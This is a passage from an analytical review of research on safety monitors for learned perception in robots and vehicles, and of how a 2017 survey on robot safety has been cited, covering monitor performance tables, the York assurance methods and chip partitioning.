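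They placed three monitors in series. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the range engineers designed the system for. The second compares four properties of the image, such as brightness and saturation, with those of the training images. The third examines the network's internal values after it processes the image. In the table, the first three columns of figures are percentages of all test images, and the last column is calculated from them.

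| Monitor | Errors stopped | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Each monitor finds errors that the others miss, and together they stop nearly half of the errors. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the three types are complementary. The last column is less encouraging, because the combined monitors reject about 41% of all images, yet the remaining outputs are only slightly more reliable than before. The monitors stopped errors on 9.7% of images, while rejecting 41% of the images at random would have stopped errors on about 8.2%.

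Some of this is due to the test. Dario and colleagues counted an output as wrong unless the predicted and true runway outlines overlapped by at least 70% of their combined area, so some "errors" are outlines that are slightly out of place. The monitor for operating conditions is also meant to reject images from outside the approved range, even when the network's output is correct. The monitors were simple examples chosen to illustrate each type.

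The team also corrupted the test images with blur, fog, noise and changes in brightness. Under the weakest noise, the image monitor stopped all errors, but only by rejecting almost every image. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, but the monitor of internal values stopped errors on only 4.7%. Dario and colleagues consider mass rejection acceptable for rare, abnormal images, but conclude that availability is still too low for use in safety-critical systems.

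### From wrong outputs to accidents

The number of errors a monitor misses doesn't determine how they affect the robot. In the illustration, the monitor missed ten errors in 1,000 images. Suppose the images come from the warehouse robot's camera at ten per second. Ten scattered errors concerning a distant shelf would have no effect. If the errors were consecutive and concerned a worker in the robot's path, the worker would be missing from the robot's representation for a full second. At 1.5 m/s, the robot would travel 1.5 m in that time, more than the 1.05 m it needs to stop. The monitor would get the same score in both cases. The 38 false alarms also matter. They occur every 2.6 seconds on average, and a robot that made a full stop for each would get little done.

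Guerin and colleagues used a driving simulator to compare a monitor's performance on individual images with its effect on the car's safety and availability. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and an emergency braking system had to detect the person with a neural network. The team ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels. On individual images, the monitor appeared to work well, stopping about three quarters of the network's errors and wrongly rejecting 6.5% of the images. Without the monitor, accidents occurred in 15% of the runs. The monitor prevented only half of them and cut availability by 80%. Any alarm stopped the car and ended the run, so a single false alarm could prevent all the remaining driving. The share of accidents prevented is only a rough estimate because there were about eight accidents, but the loss of availability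 is too large to dismiss.

Stopping is a plausible response for a car on a city street, but Ferreira and colleagues observe that it may be unsafe on a highway. Robots in contact with people, such as the MIRAS walker, cannot always stop safely either. Ferreira and colleagues also note that handing control to a human driver is hazardous when the situation needs a fast reaction. Control engineers usually fall back on a simpler controller that does not depend on the suspect component, but no such controller exists for many visual tasks.

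In another of Guerin and colleagues' experiments, a network proposed emergency landing zones for a drone, and a monitor checked each zone at higher resolution. If every zone failed, the drone cut its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when the team scored the proposed zones one by one, but only about a third when they scored the place where the drone would come down. Rejecting a good zone can make the drone land somewhere worse, and in some cases the monitor reduced safety.

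Designers can at least design a monitor to catch the errors that matter most. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a monitor that learns to predict whether an object detector has missed a person, instead of estimating the detector's error in general. This addresses the severity of the errors that go undetected, but the robot still needs a safe response to the alarm.

### The York approach

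In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues at the University of York (2024) place such questions within a wider safety process. They hold that established safety engineering still applies to autonomous systems. Engineers should still look for single points of failure, analyze hazards and write a safety case, but they need additional methods for open environments and learned components.

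The group offers two main sets of guidance. SACE covers the whole autonomous system in eight phases, from defining where it will operate to verifying the finished design. AMLAS covers each learned component, including its safety requirements, training data, testing and behavior on the final hardware. Each phase produces evidence for a specific part of the safety case. In the SACE phase that addresses the fallback problem, engineers must assume that the system will sometimes leave the conditions it was designed for, and plan how it will stay safe if a human cannot reasonably take over.

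This fits with the work in Toulouse, where Ferreira and colleagues also regard hazard analysis and traditional monitors as indispensable. Engineers have applied AMLAS to wildfire detection from satellites and to emergency braking for pedestrians, the latter without help from AMLAS's developers. These applications show that people can build a safety case this way, but they do not show that the resulting systems have fewer accidents.

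McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that their guidance does not say precisely how much evidence a safety case needs. They also think the long-established model of faults, errors and failures needs reconsidering for machine learning, where a wrong answer may not result from an identifiable defect. For the runway detector, their process would require engineers to set a performance target and plan what the aircraft does when a monitor rejects an image, but it would not establish whether a residual hazard of 10.5%, or of 1%, is low enough.

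## How the survey has been cited

Other researchers have cited the 2017 survey mainly as background. Seven citing works illustrate this, four from outside the authors' laboratory and three from inside it, but they are not a complete list. The outside researchers discuss the survey in only a sentence or two, and none of them disputes it there. There is no sign of a published rebuttal.

A citation shows that an author knew of the survey and found it useful for some purpose, but not that the methods it covers work or that anyone adopted them. Engineers may have adopted the methods even if few citations of the survey discuss them, because an engineer who adopts a method normally cites the paper that introduced it rather than a survey.

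### Hospital robots without a technician

Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments*, cite the survey in the second sentence of their introduction to support the point that monitoring matters most where a skilled technician is rarely present and robots may come close to people. The team works at a university of applied sciences in Germany and took part in ROPOD, a European project on wheeled robots that move beds and trolleys through hospitals. Although the paper appeared online in 2022, its newest references date from April 2018, so the team probably wrote it within about a year of the survey, and the citation is better evidence of early attention than of lasting influence.

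The paper describes a "black box" for robots, modeled on aircraft flight recorders. The device has its own power supply and stores data from different parts of the robot in a common format, so that a remote technician can look for the cause of a failure. Separate monitors check each component. For a laser scanner, one monitor checks whether the operating system recognizes the scanner, and another checks whether its messages are still arriving. A rule-based program then links symptoms to causes. For example, it diagnoses a broken motor if the robot reports errors at startup and a wheel turns freely.

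These monitors serve a different purpose from the ones SMOF produces. In the warehouse example, the scanner is connected and sends correct readings, but a program discards them, so both checks would pass while the robot drove toward the worker. The recorder would help only afterward. If it stored the readings alongside the program's distance estimates, a technician could see that the scanner had measured 40 centimeters while the program was still using three meters.

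Mitrevski and colleagues cite the survey as a reason for their work on hospital robots but take no method from it. They decided which failures to look for by applying failure mode and effects analysis both to the whole hospital system and to each robot. They had tested their prototype only in a laboratory set up to resemble the hospital, and they acknowledge that this does not fully represent real use.

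Luckcuck and colleagues make the only direct comparison between this survey and their own. They describe a survey on safety-critical robotics, most likely this one, as identifying seven focus areas for robots that can work safely alongside people in unstructured environments. They say their own survey differs in scope because it covers formal methods for any type of autonomous robot.

### A gap between standards and flexible robots

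In *Jiao*, Yen, Huang and colleagues (2026) credit the survey with identifying "the gap between industrial standards and modern robotic flexibility" and present their system, also called Jiao, as a way to address it. This is the most specific use of the survey by outside authors, and it fits Guiochet's complaint in 2016 that standards gave little specific guidance. But the survey's claim about standards dates from 2017 and needs checking again. Yen and colleagues cite a 2025 edition of the standard for industrial robot applications but don't discuss whether it narrows the gap.

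Robot makers increasingly run motor control, camera processing and users' applications on one chip to save money, weight and power. The programs then compete for processor time and memory, so heavy camera processing can delay motor control. Jiao uses existing software to divide the chip into partitions, each with its own processor cores, memory and devices. One partition runs the users' applications and another controls the motors. A third contains a safety component that can disable the motors or engage the brakes even if the control software has stopped responding.

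People also keep changing robots after delivery. Specialists configure a car's control computers at the factory, whereas an engineer on a production line may adjust a robot's force limits without knowing how this affects the rest of the system. In Jiao's design, the engineer requests the change through a familiar programming interface. The system checks the new value and adds a checksum, a sequence number and a timestamp to the message, so that the motor-control partition can reject damaged, repeated or outdated messages. If an update fails, the robot keeps its last valid settings.

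To test the partitioning, Yen and colleagues recorded the control messages of an industrial robot arm for ten minutes in each configuration. The control cycle should repeat every millisecond, or 1,000 microseconds (µs). The table shows how far the cycles deviated from their normal length.

| Measure | Shared chip | Partitioned chip |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 12.58 µs | 1.95 µs |
| Deviation that 99% of cycles stay within | 69.0 µs | 7.8 µs |
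| Largest deviation | 321.5 µs | 32.8 µs |
| Cycles off by more than 50 µs | 2.04% | 0% |
| Missed cycles | 0 | 0 |

Partitioning clearly made the timing more regular, which matters for an arm whose joints have to move together. The effect on safety is less clear, since the shared chip did not miss a cycle either. At 1.5 m/s, the warehouse robot would travel about half a millimeter during the largest deviation, so the improvement would barely change its stopping distance.

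The experiment also did not test the parts of Jiao that address the gap in standards. Yen and colleagues leave injecting faults and measuring how many the message checks catch for future work, and they report no trial in which engineers changed a robot's settings. The safety component checks that the other software is responding and that commands stay within preset bounds, but it does not observe the robot's surroundings, so it would pass a command to drive at a permitted speed even if a worker stood in the way.

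### Causes of failure in physical AI

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites the survey as background in explaining why AI systems that act in the physical world fail. The survey is one of four sources for a list of causes that includes incompatible interfaces, delays, worn hardware, human error and deliberate attacks, and the only source for the statement that physical components can start a failure as well as be affected by one.

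Yang and colleagues cite the 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues for the more specific warning that duplicate sensors are not independent if they share a power supply or a calibration fault. They also compare their paper with 21 other surveys on related subjects, but not with the 2017 survey.

The main contribution is a framework for managing a system's risks from research and design, through data and model development, to deployment. It groups 19 requirements, such as reliability and human oversight, under five principles. One of the accidents that motivated it happened in San Francisco, where a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian. The perception software had misclassified the situation, and the planner pulled the car over instead of keeping it still.

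A hypothetical example shows how such errors spread. An impact shifts a robot's camera, so an obstacle appears farther from the planned path than it is, and the planner leaves too little room. As the robot turns, the obstacle leaves the camera's view, so the robot keeps relying on the old estimate without the observations that could have corrected it.

Information can also be correct but out of date. A robot may check that a corridor is clear and start moving just after someone has stepped into it. Yang and colleagues therefore want engineers to track how old an observation is when the robot acts on it. The warehouse robot needs 1.05 m to stop for a stationary obstacle, but 1.80 m if its distance reading is already half a second old.

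The paper also puts a price on interrupted work, which SMOF's permissiveness requirement does not do. If the costs stay constant, its formula reduces to:

cost per completed task = (*c* + *f*(1 − *p*)) / *p*

Here *c* is the cost of each attempt, *f* is the extra cost of a failed attempt, including any human help, and *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. In the paper's invented example, *c* is about 1.106 and *f* is 2. A completed task costs 1.24 if 96% of attempts succeed and 1.98, about 60% more, if 78% do. A safety monitor that often stops the robot for no reason would raise the cost in the same way.

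Test results add uncertainty to this figure. A robot that succeeds in 288 of 300 trials has an observed success rate of 96%, but a cautious estimate at 95% confidence is 93.7%, which raises the cost per task from 1.24 to 1.31. The calculation helps decide whether a robot is affordable, but not whether it is safe, because a completed task can still involve a near miss. Yang and colleagues list real-world validation of the framework as future work.

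### Citations from Toulouse

Three papers from LAAS-CNRS cite the survey. They show that colleagues know and use it, but they are not evidence of interest elsewhere.

*A hierarchical fault tolerant architecture for an autonomous robot* (2020) describes a robot controller that combines a fault tree with an ordered set of recovery modules. Its developers tested it with a strategy that puts safety first, injecting faults into a simulated airport inspection robot, and considered the experiment a success. The survey is the first entry in the paper's bibliography, which is not alphabetical, so the paper probably cites it near the beginning, as background.

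The other two papers are by Félix Ingrand, who worked with Guiochet and Waeselynck on the study of navigation bugs in the robot Mana. In *Recent Trends in Formal Validation and Verification of Autonomous Robots Software*, Ingrand (2019) doubts that insurers and certification agencies will accept autonomous vehicles and aircraft without proof that their most critical software is reliable. However, formal models are much easier to obtain for some kinds of robot software than for others.

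In a talk abstract hosted by the University of York, Ingrand writes that complete verification of an autonomous robot's software is not yet feasible. The related paper, *Verification of Autonomous Robots*, therefore starts with individual components. Programmers specify each component in a tool called GenoM, which generates code from the specification and can also generate models for existing verification tools. This addresses a weakness of Safe-ROS, where engineers proved properties of a model they had written separately from the program. Ingrand excludes learned models from this approach.

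The survey appears in both of Ingrand's bibliographies, which is unsurprising because verification is one of its subjects. A bibliography entry alone does not show whether Ingrand relied on the survey for any particular claim.

### What regulators need to know

Citations reflect what researchers find useful to mention, which may differ from what regulators need. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) reports on a workshop with regulatory and assurance bodies, connected with a research project called CRADLE. The organizers prepared three questions, with an autonomous inspection robot as the example:

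- What challenges do participants foresee in assuring that such a robot is safe?
- What types of evidence do they expect in the case for its safety?
- Should that case differ from one for a system that a person operates, and if so, how?

The questions came from the organizers, so they show what researchers wanted to learn from regulators, not what regulators concluded. Even so, two of the three questions are about the safety case and its evidence, and the outside authors do not cite the survey on that subject.

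Some of the citing works could contribute to such a case. Yen and colleagues' measurements could support a claim that motor control stays on schedule, and Ingrand's approach could support claims about individual components. Mitrevski and colleagues' recorder could provide data on failures during use.

A safety case for a forklift can rely partly on a trained driver to notice a person lying on the floor. For the warehouse robot, engineers would still have to show that its sensors, perception software and safety monitor can together detect that person. Evidence of regular motor timing or a proof about one component would not be enough.
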